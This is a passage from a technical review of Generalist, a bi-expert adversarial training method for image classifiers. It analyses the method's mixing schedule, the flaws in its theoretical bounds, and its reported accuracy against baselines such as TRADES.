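The mixing ratio, γ, changes during training. Wang and Wang set its value at epochs 0, 40, 80 and 120 and interpolate linearly between them. They compared eight such schedules, with copies every 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 epochs, and preferred the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, which keep γ at 1 until epoch 80 and then lower it linearly to 0 at epoch 120.

The clean expert's share of the global model is 1 − γ, which is zero before epoch 80. The copy at epoch 75 overwrites everything the expert has learned so far, and the copy at epoch 80 overwrites what it learns in the next five epochs. Its first 80 epochs therefore have almost no effect on the final network. Only the optimiser's momentum could carry anything over, and at a momentum of 0.9 the effect of past gradients fades within a few dozen updates.

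Until epoch 75, the global model is a running average of an adversarially trained network. Wang and Wang had found a year earlier, in *Self-ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (2022), that a network averaged this way could deteriorate late in training. Generalist changes what goes into the average during those late epochs. After epoch 80, it runs eight rounds of five epochs each. In every round, one copy of the global model trains on clean images and another continues adversarial training.

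The next table shows, for the end of some of these rounds, how much of the global model remains from its weights at the start of the round and how much it has taken from each expert since. The figures are calculated from the published schedule for batches of 128 images.

| Epochs | γ | Weights from the start of the round | Robust expert | Clean expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–85 | 1 to 0.875 | 14% | 79% | 7% |
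| 90–95 | 0.75 to 0.625 | 14% | 57% | 28% |
| 100–105 | 0.5 to 0.375 | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| 110–115 | 0.25 to 0.125 | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| 115–120 | 0.125 to 0 | 14% | 4% | 82% |

By the last round, the global model takes in about 20 times as much from the clean expert as from the robust one. The clean expert had the same weights as the global model at epoch 115 and has trained on clean images for at most five epochs since, so the global model at epoch 120 is the model from epoch 115 plus a small change, most of it from clean training. If the clean expert were an ordinary network, the result would have almost no robustness. The global model's robustness comes from earlier adversarial training and has to last through eight short periods of clean training, whose effect the robust expert offsets less and less.

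How far the clean expert moves in five epochs matters as much as γ. In the earlier two-weight example with opposed gradients, the clean loss is lowest at b = 2 and the adversarial loss at b = −1. Suppose the global model and both experts have b = −1 at epoch 80. If each expert jumped to its own best value in every round, the preferred schedule would finish at b = 1.81, close to the clean optimum. If each expert's average position during a round were only a tenth of the way to its best value, the schedule would finish at about b = −0.11, less than a third of the way from the robust optimum to the clean one. Ending with γ = 0 therefore gives a compromise only because the clean expert has too little time to reach its own optimum.

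How far the clean expert moves in each round depends on its learning rate, and the appendix gives only the initial value of 0.1. If the rate decays on the same schedule as the robust expert's, it is 0.007 at epoch 80 and 0.001 at epoch 120. A constant rate of 0.1 would move the clean expert much further in each round.

Some independent evidence suggests that robustness can survive brief clean training. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a robust ResNet-18 on clean data for ten epochs, its accuracy under PGD fell by only about one point. But its clean accuracy rose by just two points. Generalist's ResNet-18 beats plain adversarial training by nearly five points on clean accuracy, so its clean training probably has to change the network more. A direct test would measure the clean expert's robust accuracy just before each copy, but Wang and Wang report accuracies only for the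 global model. They also chose the best checkpoint, which may come from before epoch 120. At epoch 110, for example, the robust expert's share of the latest round is still about 25%.

The schedule also avoids averaging a robust network with an independently trained clean one, which is unlikely to produce a robust network. A constant γ of 0.5 would average the two for the first 75 epochs and then copy the result into both experts. Wang and Wang found this less robust than keeping γ at 1 until epoch 80 and then lowering it to 0.5.

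### Batch size and normalisation

Neither the Generalist paper nor its appendix gives a batch size. 128 is a reasonable assumption, because most of the CIFAR-10 methods in the table of common settings in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) use it, including one with the same 120 epochs and 0.01 learning rate as Generalist's robust ResNet-18. Besides speed, batch size affects how closely the global model follows the experts, because the decay of 0.999 applies at every update, while the global weights are copied to the experts every five epochs. With 256 images per batch, the global model would keep 38% of its old weights over those five epochs instead of 14%, and would move 36% as far as the experts instead of 56%.

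Wang and Wang also don't explain how they handle batch normalisation. Separate experts have an advantage during training, because each batch an expert normalises is either all clean or all attacked. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* found that removing clean images from the training data raised robustness by 18.3% in networks with batch normalisation. It relates this to the mismatch between the statistics of clean and attacked images.

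The global model, however, needs one set of running means and standard deviations, and it has never processed a training batch itself. Common software stores these statistics as buffers, separate from the weights that training adjusts, so a program that averages only the weights leaves the statistics out. MMagic's *average model*, part of the documentation for an image generation and editing toolkit, describes an option, off by default, to average the buffers too.

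Three choices seem plausible for Generalist:

- Average the experts' statistics with the same formula as the weights. At epoch 120, about 94% of the result would come from the clean expert.
- Take the statistics from one expert.
- Recompute them by passing training images through the global model, which again requires choosing between clean and attacked images.

Waseda's group removed almost all of a network's robustness by switching it to normalisation layers trained on clean images. The effect should be smaller in Generalist, because redistribution keeps giving both experts the same learned scales and shifts, but the choice of normalisation statistics could still move the final network along the trade-off. The choice matters much less for the experts themselves, because with the usual update rate of 0.1, an expert replaces over 99% of any copied statistics within 50 batches of its own images.

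The README in Wang and Wang's code repository lists the software requirements and one training command for each network, but the commands set neither the batch size nor the treatment of normalisation. Anyone reproducing the method would need to find both in the source files, and to check there that γ and the copies follow the published schedule, because the shares calculated above depend on it.

### Multi-task learning and meta-learning

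Multi-task learning trains a system on several known tasks together, so that what it learns for one can help with the others. Joint training on clean and attacked images is an example. Generalist also has two known tasks, but between copies it trains separate weights for each task, with separate training settings.

Meta-learning usually prepares a model to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, for example by finding starting weights from which a few training steps are enough for a new task. Generalist borrows the practice of starting training for each task from shared weights and then using the results to improve them, but it has no unfamiliar task to learn, and its global model gets no further training before use. Reptile, a meta-learning method that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018, handles one task at a time. It trains for several steps from the shared weights, then moves them part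 of the way towards the result. Generalist trains on both tasks at once and moves the shared weights after every update.

Wang and Wang adapt an argument by Nichol and his co-authors to explain why the shared start should help. A simplified version needs only two training steps, on minibatches 1 and 2, with learning rate τ. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights, and H₁ and H₂ the matrices of second derivatives. The first step changes the weights by −τg₁. At the new weights, the second gradient is approximately g₂ − τH₂g₁, so the total change is

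−τ(g₁ + g₂) + τ²H₂g₁

The two minibatches are equally likely to come in either order. Averaged over both orders, the last term becomes

½τ²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = ½τ² × the gradient of (g₁ · g₂)

Training therefore moves the weights slightly towards values where the dot product of the two gradients is larger. When that product is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on one minibatch also lowers it on the other, which should help the network generalise to new images.

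This argument only weakly supports redistribution in particular. Ordinary SGD has the same extra term without any copying. Between copies, both minibatches belong to the same expert, so the term favours agreement among clean batches or among attacked batches, while the trade-off depends on agreement between clean and attacked batches. Redistribution might encourage that agreement over successive rounds, since each expert starts from weights that the other has helped to move, but the argument does not isolate this effect.

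### Training cost

Training a second network adds little computation because the attack accounts for most of it. For each minibatch, the robust expert needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for its update, and the clean expert adds a twelfth. TRADES with a 10-step attack needs about the same, since its update uses both the clean and the attacked images.

Wang and Wang timed both methods with a ResNet-18 on the RTX 3090 graphics card. TRADES took 414 minutes. Generalist took 397 minutes when the experts trained one after the other and 342 when they trained in parallel, so the clean expert's training seems to take about 55 minutes. Under the preferred schedule, skipping the clean expert's first 80 epochs should save about two-thirds of that time and leave the final network essentially unchanged. On ImageNet, where the attack has only three steps, the clean expert adds one gradient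 computation to the four already needed, so its share of the computation is larger.

Generalist needs more memory during training because it stores three sets of weights and a separate optimiser state for each expert. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, each set takes about 44 megabytes at the usual precision. After training, the program can discard both experts. The remaining network is the same size as one trained with any single-network method and classifies an image just as quickly.

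## What the theory of bi-expert training proves

Wang and Wang support their method with a theorem that bounds the global model's error, and Wang, Mo and colleagues added a theorem about stability in 2025. Neither theorem shows that separate training is better than joint training. The error bound is false as stated, but the stability theorem gives a reason for redistribution.

### The regret bound

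Each minibatch defines a loss function ℓ, which takes a network's weights and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training draws these functions at random from some distribution. According to Wang and Wang, the global model θg then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any fixed set of weights θ:

E[ℓ(θg)] ≤ E[ℓ(θ)] + R_T/T + 2√((2/T) × log(1/δ))

E is the average over the distribution, so the left side is the global model's expected loss on new data from both tasks. T is the number of updates, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. R_T is the mean of the two experts' regrets, each measured on that expert's own loss. An expert's regret is its total loss over training minus the total loss of the best single set of weights chosen in hindsight.

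The last term allows for an unlucky draw of minibatches. With 391 updates in each of 120 epochs, T is 46,920, and for δ = 5% the term is about 0.023. But that calculation counts every minibatch as new data, although training reuses the same images in every epoch. With only the 391 updates of the first epoch, the term is about 0.25, a quarter of the loss's range.

Wang and Wang conclude that reducing an expert's regret, for example with a better optimiser or learning rate, also lowers the bound on the global model's error.

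### Online-to-batch conversion

The proof adapts online-to-batch conversion, a standard way to turn regret during training into a guarantee on new data:

1. The weights at each update depend only on earlier minibatches, so the next minibatch is a fair test of them. Averaged over training, their expected loss therefore exceeds their observed loss by at most √((2/T) × log(1/δ)), with probability 1 − δ.
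2. By the definition of regret, the observed loss exceeds that of any fixed θ on the same minibatches by at most the regret divided by T.
3. The observed loss of θ exceeds its expected loss by at most the same margin as in step 1, again with probability 1 − δ.
4. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's value at an average of points is at most the average of its values there. The averaged weights therefore do at least as well as the individual weights did on average.

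Steps 1 and 3 can each fail with probability up to δ, so the probability that at least one fails is up to 2δ. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) and *Learning-Augmented Private Algorithms for Multiple Quantile Release* (2022) both correct for this by replacing log(1/δ) with log(2/δ). In the example above, this raises the last term only from 0.023 to 0.025.

The convexity needed in step 4 is a bigger problem. Wang and Wang justify it by noting that a convex loss can stand in for the count of errors. Cross-entropy is convex in a network's output scores, but not in its weights. If it were convex in the weights, no two networks could have a loss barrier between them. Without convexity, a result in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) still applies to a set of weights picked at random from the training run, but not to the average of the weights over that run.

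Step 4 also concerns an average that counts every update equally, whereas the global model mostly reflects the last few epochs. Wang, Mo and colleagues write "approximately equal" at this step, arguing that if the weights converge, their plain average converges to the same limit. That is true after infinitely many updates, but a plain average over 120 epochs would still include the almost untrained weights from the start.

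### A counterexample with convex losses

The bound fails even when the losses are convex. In the standard conversion, the regret is computed for the same weights that the last step averages, using the same losses that appear in the bound. Wang and Wang start with such a regret but then replace it with R_T, calling it obvious that R_T is at least as large. The following counterexample is this reference's own analysis.

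Take a network with a single weight θ between 0 and 1, and let

clean loss = θ²

adversarial loss = 0.1(θ − 1)²

The clean expert stays at 0 and the robust expert at 1. Each has zero loss on its own task, so both regrets are zero and R_T = 0. Equal mixing puts the global model at 0.5, where the clean loss is 0.25, the adversarial loss is 0.025 and their average is 0.1375. Joint training with equal weights on the two losses settles at θ = 1/11, where the average is only 0.0455. With that θ, the bound becomes 0.1375 ≤ 0.0455 plus the sampling term. For δ = 5%, the sampling term falls below the 0.092 gap between the two averages after about 2,830 updates, or just over seven epochs, and the bound is false from then on.

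Redistribution adds too little to R_T/T to fix this. Suppose that copying every five epochs sets both experts to 0.5, and that they return to 0 and 1 at the same rate within 100 updates. With 1,955 updates between copies, redistribution adds at most 0.1375 × 100/1,955, or about 0.007.

The bound fails because R_T leaves out each expert's loss on the other's task. The robust expert's clean loss is 1, and the clean expert's adversarial loss is 0.1. Jensen's inequality does give a valid bound here, the mean of all four losses, which is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0.1)/4 = 0.275. But training an expert on its own task does not control its loss on the other, and an ordinary network trained on clean data has almost no accuracy under attack.

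Measuring the regret of the averaged weights on both losses would make the theorem correct for convex losses. But the theorem would then apply equally to a jointly trained network, and improving an expert on its own task would no longer always lower the bound.

Even if the original bound were true, it would not show that separate training is better, because it compares the global model with a single θ that has to do both tasks. By definition, no single set of weights has a lower average loss than the joint optimum, so the global model could at best match it.

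### When averaging experts loses nothing

In the counterexample, the global model is still on the trade-off frontier. Joint training would also settle at θ = 0.5 if the adversarial loss had 10/11 of the total weight, so a different mixing ratio is enough to reach any other compromise. With more than one weight, averaging can leave the frontier altogether. Quadratic losses show when this happens:

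clean loss = ½(θ − c)ᵀA(θ − c)

adversarial loss = ½(θ − r)ᵀB(θ − r)

The clean expert settles at c and the robust expert at r. The matrices A and B describe curvature, or how steeply each loss rises in each direction. Joint training with a share β for the adversarial loss settles where the weighted gradients cancel:

(1 − β)A(θ − c) + βB(θ − r) = 0

Substituting the experts' average, θ = (1 − γ)c + γr, gives

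(1 − β)γ × A(r − c) = β(1 − γ) × B(r − c)

If the curvatures are proportional, with B = kA, the two sides are equal when β = γ/(γ + k(1 − γ)), so every average of the experts is the joint optimum for some β. If A(r − c) and B(r − c) point in different directions, no β makes the two sides equal for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so some other set of weights has a lower loss on both tasks.

This is what went wrong in the earlier problem, which had clean loss 9a² + b² and adversarial loss (a − 1)² + 9(b − 1)². Averaging the experts equally gave a loss of 2.5 on each task, while joint training gave 0.9 on each. Joint training could also reach an adversarial loss of about 0.35 at the averaged experts' clean loss of 2.5.

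Research on merging models leads to a similar condition. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) explains that plain averaging is the right merge if each model's uncertainty about its weights is the same in every direction, which corresponds to equal curvature. In *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the difference between the jointly trained weights and the average, without assuming quadratic losses. For models trained with a standard penalty on large weights, this difference depends on how much each loss's gradient changes between its own expert and the joint model. If these changes are small, the experts can be averaged with little error.

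Generalist uses the same mixing ratio for every weight, but curvature can also guide the averaging. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) takes a larger share of each weight from the model whose predictions are more sensitive to it. In the two-weight problem, weighting by curvature gives exactly the uneven shares that reach the joint optimum. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), two versions of this approach merged models fine-tuned on eight datasets significantly better than plain averaging did. But the sensitivities are only informative near each model's own weights, so the 2021 paper merged only models with the same starting weights.

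Averaging repeatedly during training can make up for some of this. In *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, Charles and Konečný (2021) studied methods in which several learners start from shared weights, train separately for K steps and then combine their results. They proved that on quadratic losses, this is equivalent to training one model on an altered loss. With learning rate η, the altered loss replaces each learner's curvature matrix A with (I − (I − ηA)ᴷ)/η, where I is the identity matrix. When K = 1, the new matrix equals A, so the method is joint training. When K is very large, the new matrix has the same curvature in every direction, so the method gives the plain average of the separate optima.

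The table applies their formula to the two-weight problem, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the experts' plain average as the new shared starting point.

| Steps between averages | Final a | Final b | Loss on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.23 |
| Train fully, average once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Generalist's running average and changing mixing ratio would alter these numbers, but frequent redistribution should still bring the experts closer to the result of joint training. Charles and Konečný add that taking more steps between averages can speed up convergence, though to a less accurate point.

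On convex losses, then, separate training can match joint training but not improve on its frontier. Any gain must come from something this analysis leaves out. Neural network losses are not convex, so joint training may settle in a poor region that separate experts avoid. Training time is also limited, and experts with their own learning rates may use it better. Finally, the frontier for training loss differs from the one for test accuracy, and averaging may help a network generalise.

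### The gradient-alignment argument

Wang and Wang argue for redistribution using the gradient expansion from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), the Reptile paper by Nichol and his co-authors. The expansion's alignment term favours agreement only between minibatches from the same task.

The full derivation in Wang and Wang's appendix tries to bring in the other task. After a copy, the clean expert starts from θg = pθn + qθr, where p and q are the experts' shares. They write its weights after further training as

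[pθn − gradient terms] + [qθr − second-derivative terms]

They interpret the first bracket as progress on the clean task, and the second as better generalisation combined with an update from the robust expert. But all the gradients and second derivatives come from the clean loss. The brackets only split the starting weights between two groups of terms, and any other split would be just as valid. The 2023 version also subtracts one second-derivative term from another that is equal to it on average, which would cancel the alignment effect. Wang, Mo and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus.

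The expansion is accurate only when the learning rate times the number of steps is small. For k steps at learning rate τ, the alignment term has ½(k − 1)τ times the weight of the ordinary gradient term. Generalist takes 1,955 steps between copies. If the clean expert's learning rate is about 0.007 at epoch 80, the alignment term, which the expansion treats as a small correction, has almost seven times the weight of the gradient term. Nichol and his co-authors also turned off momentum because it reduced performance, whereas Generalist uses a momentum of 0.9.

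If the argument held, it would favour joint training, because a single network that alternated between clean and attacked minibatches would get an alignment term between the two tasks from each pair of successive updates. In Generalist, such a term can arise only across copies of the network.

### Stability and the distance between experts

The theorem from 2025 concerns how much the result depends on any one training image. Wang, Mo and colleagues call an algorithm ε-stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any test example by at most ε. Stable algorithms tend to have a small gap between training and test loss. If expert a has stability εₐ and share γₐ, the theorem gives this bound for the global model:

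ε_g ≤ Σ γₐεₐ + C × Σ γₐ‖θₐ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ is the previous global model, and ‖θₐ − θ̄‖ is the distance between its weights and the expert's. The constant C depends on how fast the loss changes with the network's outputs and on how sharply those outputs curve as the weights change.

The proof compares the global model with an ensemble, which runs both experts and averages their outputs. Near θ̄, a network's output is roughly a linear function of its weights, so averaging the experts' weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance from θ̄, which produces the second term.

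That term gives a sound reason for redistribution. Right after redistribution, both experts have the global model's weights, so the distance is zero. The distance grows as they train on different tasks, and halving it cuts the term to a quarter. Without redistribution, the experts could move so far apart that the linear approximation would be useless.

The proof of the first term has a gap. It relies on a lemma that the change in the ensemble's loss is at most the weighted average of the changes in the experts' losses, but this does not follow from convexity. Suppose the loss is the square of the output, and replacing one training image changes the experts' outputs from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1. Neither expert's loss changes, but the ensemble's output falls from 1 to 0, so its loss changes by 1. Defining stability by changes in the outputs instead of the loss would repair this step. The proof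 also needs both experts to be stable on the same test image, while the theorem assumes only that each is stable on its own task.

Wang, Mo and colleagues conclude that combining the experts does not amplify their instability, but the distance term allows some amplification whenever the experts have moved away from θ̄. Stability also does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that ignored its training data would be perfectly stable.

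## What bi-expert training achieves in experiments

In its developers' main comparisons, Generalist has higher clean accuracy than the other robust networks, and higher accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack than standard adversarial training wherever they tested both. It is less clear that training two experts separately produces these gains, because Generalist also averages its weights over time and moves from attacked to clean images late in training, and its baselines appear to do neither.

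### Clean and robust accuracy

The table shows the main results as clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. Wang and Wang reported the results for CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and the smaller CIFAR-100 network, and Wang, Mo and colleagues added those for the larger CIFAR-100 network and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR and SVHN, 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. TRADES uses λ = 6 in the CIFAR rows, and its setting for SVHN and MNIST is not stated.

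| Data and network | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 83.91 / 48.20 | 89.09 / 46.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 85.11 / 52.19 | 91.03 / 52.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 59.93 / 23.72 | 62.97 / 23.96 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74 / 25.64 | – | 66.66 / 26.86 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | – | 93.10 / 45.52 | 94.11 / 45.41 |
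| MNIST, ResNet-18 | – | 99.07 / 92.17 | 99.24 / 92.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02 / 34.96 | – | 65.48 / 35.88 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 / 38.14 | – | 68.92 / 39.60 |

With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Generalist beats standard adversarial training by 4.8 points on clean images and 1.7 points under attack. TRADES beats Generalist by 2.1 points under attack but trails it by 5.2 points on clean images. Generalist's most impressive result is with the larger CIFAR-10 network, where it beats TRADES by 5.9 points on clean images and 0.7 points under attack.

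These robust accuracies look sound. On the ResNet-18, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 changed Generalist's accuracy only from 50.01% to 50.00%, so the extra steps barely strengthened the attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 56.68% of images correctly classified, about ten points more than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack did. If the robustness came from obscured gradients, Square Attack would probably cause more errors than the gradient-based attacks. Chance differences between training runs don't explain the lead over standard training either, since the standard deviation over five runs in Wang and Wang's appendix is between 0.1 and 0.5 points on each measure.

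The gains on other datasets are less even. On SVHN, Generalist is a point more accurate than TRADES on clean images and equally robust. On MNIST, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 gains 2.9 points of clean accuracy over standard training but only 0.09 points of robust accuracy. The 0.09 figure probably understates the gain, because Wang and Wang report that the standard network has 23.87% accuracy under AutoAttack but 21.98% under one of the attacks AutoAttack contains. A network's accuracy under AutoAttack can't exceed its accuracy under any of those attacks, so the two figures can't both describe the same network.

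The ImageNet test used 5,000 validation images. With the ResNet-50, Generalist classified 73 more clean images correctly (1.46 points) and 46 more attacked ones (0.92 points). If the two networks made their mistakes independently, the difference between them would have a standard error of about one point, and neither lead would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Testing both networks on the same images reduces that uncertainty by an unknown amount. Generalist also leads with the larger network, so a small real gain is likely.

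Robust networks still lose more clean accuracy than the two papers suggest, because the ordinarily trained networks they are compared with are weak. Wang and Wang's ordinarily trained WideResNet reached 93.30% on CIFAR-10, only 2.3 points ahead of Generalist. Hou and Liu's slightly shallower WideResNet reached 95.37%, which would put Generalist 4.3 points behind. The difference is much greater on CIFAR-100, where Wang and Wang's ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached 65.74% and Hou and Liu's reached 75.42%. The remaining gap there could therefore be about 12 points instead of 3.

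The text of the 2023 paper incorrectly gives Generalist a clean error of 6.7% with the larger CIFAR-10 network. The paper's table lists its accuracy as 91.03%, which means an error of 8.97%. The 6.7% is the error of the ordinary network in the same table.

### Corrupted images

Wang, Mo and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the test images with distortions such as blur and brightness changes. None of the networks had been trained on these distortions. The table gives percentage accuracy at the most severe level of distortion and compares Generalist's lead there with its lead on the original images.

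| Data and network | Standard adversarial training | Generalist | Lead on corrupted images | Lead on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 75.20 | 77.67 | 2.47 | 4.77 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-32-10 | 74.83 | 79.25 | 4.42 | 3.71 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | 41.44 | 48.51 | 7.07 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet-32-10 | 42.10 | 50.60 | 8.50 | 8.92 |

The paper presents these results as evidence that Generalist also works on kinds of image change absent from training. In three of the four rows, however, its lead on corrupted images is smaller than its lead on the originals or only slightly larger, as one would expect if the network were simply better at classifying images. The lead on corrupted images is clearly larger only for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Generalist also beat the best single-network method by 0.6 to 2.9 points on two related collections, CIFAR-10-P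 and CIFAR-100-P.

In both papers, the largest gains in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 are on birds, cats, deer and dogs, which are hard for all the robust networks, while accuracy on cars, ships and lorries changes little. The papers also use example images to argue that Generalist attends to the object where other methods rely on the background. These examples are weak evidence, because the researchers picked images that Generalist classified correctly and the other methods did not. Images that only the other methods classified correctly might suggest the opposite.

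### The mixing schedule and the interval between copies

Wang and Wang tested how the mixing ratio γ and the number of epochs between copies affect a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The preferred schedule for γ was 1, 1, 1 and 0. Raising the last value, which gives the robust expert more influence at the end of training, gradually increased robust accuracy and slightly reduced clean accuracy, so it can be used to adjust the balance between the two.

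The schedule 1, 1, 0.8, 0.2 did worse on both measures. Wang and Wang conclude that a better starting point helps both accuracy and robustness. The schedule probably did worse because it starts to mix in the clean expert after epoch 40, while the first copy comes only at epoch 75. By then about 16% of the recent average comes from a clean network that has trained on its own from the start, and averaging such a network with a robust one tends to damage both. Wang, Mo and colleagues also found that lowering γ early hurt overall performance.

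Wang and Wang tried intervals of 1 to 15 epochs between copies. As the interval grew, clean accuracy rose and then fell, while robust accuracy did roughly the reverse and was lowest in the middle of the range. Changing the interval therefore also trades clean accuracy against robustness. The recovery in robustness at longer intervals suggests that the experts had not drifted too far apart, since averaging them should then have hurt performance on both tasks. Neither paper reports a run with two experts and no copying, which would show how much the copying contributes.

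### Separate averaging, optimisers and learning rates

According to Wang and Wang, one advantage of separate experts is that each can have its own training methods. To test this, they first added a further running average to one expert or both. Averaging only the clean expert raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, while averaging only the robust expert shifted the balance toward robustness. Averaging both improved the global model overall. They suggest that an averaged expert learns its task faster, so averaging only one leaves the other behind.

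Wang and Wang also write that weight averaging can't improve both clean and robust accuracy in a jointly trained network, and they count standard adversarial training as joint training. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* contradicts this, since an EMA raised both accuracies of standard adversarial training in all eight of its comparisons. Wang and Wang's own test suggests that averaging is important, since more of it helped a method that already averages its weights at every update.

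Both experts used SGD in the main experiments, so the 89.09% and 46.07% in the main table did not come from using a different optimiser for each expert. The 2023 paper is inconsistent about which combination is best. Its chart caption recommends Adam for the clean expert and SGD for the robust one, but its text says that SGD still gives the best results. The 2025 paper agrees with the caption.

Learning rates have a much larger effect. The appendix gives five combinations for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

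| Clean expert's initial rate | Robust expert's initial rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90.12 | 41.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 (default) | 89.09 | 46.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 90.45 | 43.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 88.25 | 42.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 88.40 | 48.03 |

The appendix labels the last column AutoAttack, but the default's 46.37% in that column matches its accuracy under only one of AutoAttack's attacks in the main table. Under the full set, the main table gives 46.07%. The 48.03% in the bottom row may therefore also come from one attack, and it would probably be slightly lower under the full set.

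The bottom row is still arguably the best result for this network. Compared with the default, it loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy and gains 1.7 points of robustness. It is about as robust as TRADES at λ = 6 and has 4.5 points more clean accuracy. Both experts use the same learning rate here, so any benefit from separate settings presumably comes from their different weight decays. Neither paper tests the effect of using different weight decays.

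In the table, lowering the robust expert's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises robustness by 4.5 points when the clean expert's rate is 0.1. Generalist's lead in robustness over standard adversarial training is only 1.7 points. The papers report the robust expert's learning rate but not the baseline's. If the baseline used 0.1, a better learning rate might have closed the gap without a second expert.

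### How much the baselines vary

Other groups' results for the same methods indicate how strong Wang and Wang's baselines are. Some come from two papers not yet discussed. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024), by Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, proposes CURE, which trains a single network by updating only selected parts of it. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses an ordinary network's predictions to guide a robust one. All results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

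| Source | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 84.32 / 44.37 | 83.91 / 48.20 |
| Waseda and colleagues | 83.77 / 42.42 | 81.25 / 48.54 |
| *Conserve-Update-Revise* | 82.78 / 44.63 | 82.41 / 48.37 |
| *Revisiting the Relationship* | 83.92 / 43.77 | 82.40 / 48.72 |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 |

Reported robust accuracy after standard adversarial training varies by 4.3 points, two and a half times Generalist's lead on that measure. Wang, Ye and colleagues, who proposed Robust Alignment, got 46.74% with standard adversarial training, slightly above Generalist's 46.07%. Compared with their baseline, Generalist is 6.2 points higher in clean accuracy but no more robust.

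TRADES is a more consistent baseline, because its robust accuracy varies by only 1.1 points across the five papers. Wang and Wang's TRADES network has the highest clean accuracy among them, so they did not weaken the baseline. Generalist's clean accuracy is 5 to 9 points higher than that of these TRADES networks, and its robust accuracy is 1.6 to 2.7 points lower.

The standard baseline for the larger network looks too weak. Wang and Wang's WideResNet-32-10 had 46.11% robust accuracy after standard adversarial training, while Wang, Ye and colleagues got 50.96% from a WideResNet-28-10 with almost the same clean accuracy. Robust overfitting may explain the difference. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, a similar WideResNet reached 51.94% at its best checkpoint but fell to 45.87% by the end of training, close to Wang and Wang's figure. Against the stronger baseline, Generalist's lead over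 standard training in robust accuracy would shrink from 6.8 points to about 2, but its lead in clean accuracy would still be at least 3.5 points.

The 2025 paper's selection of methods for comparison also favors Generalist. It drops TRADES at λ = 6, which beat Generalist on robustness with the ResNet-18, and keeps TRADES at λ = 1, which has a robustness of 40.32%. It adds SCORE, the method of Pang's group, and reports 87.72% clean accuracy and 32.70% AutoAttack accuracy for it. Pang and colleagues had reported 83.75% and 49.57% for their best TRADES version with the same kind of network. A different balance between clean accuracy and robustness could explain some of this difference, but is unlikely to explain the full 17-point gap in robustness.

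### Choosing checkpoints on the test images

During training, Wang and Wang measured each network on the test images and kept the checkpoint with the best balance of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new images, because the best of many checkpoints probably scored well partly by chance. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 46% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so the selection probably adds a few tenths of a point, and much of that cancels in comparisons when every method's checkpoint is chosen the same way.

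However, the rule may help Generalist more than the others. After epoch 80, its global model moves steadily from the robust end of the trade-off towards the clean end, so choosing a checkpoint also means choosing a balance between clean accuracy and robustness, much as trying several final values of γ would. TRADES uses a fixed λ throughout each run, so getting the same choice would take several complete runs.

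Wang and Wang appear to have chosen the schedule, the copying interval and the learning rates on CIFAR-10 test results as well. The other datasets are a fairer check, because the researchers reused similar settings there without much tuning. Generalist kept its lead in clean accuracy on them, which is good evidence that the method itself works. Its lead over standard training with a ResNet shrank to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet, though tuning for CIFAR-10 is only one possible reason.

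Different rules for choosing checkpoints also make papers hard to compare. Wang, Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, regardless of clean accuracy. This rule favours earlier, more robust checkpoints and may partly explain why their standard baseline is more robust than Wang and Wang's but less accurate on clean images.

### Comparison with an averaged single network

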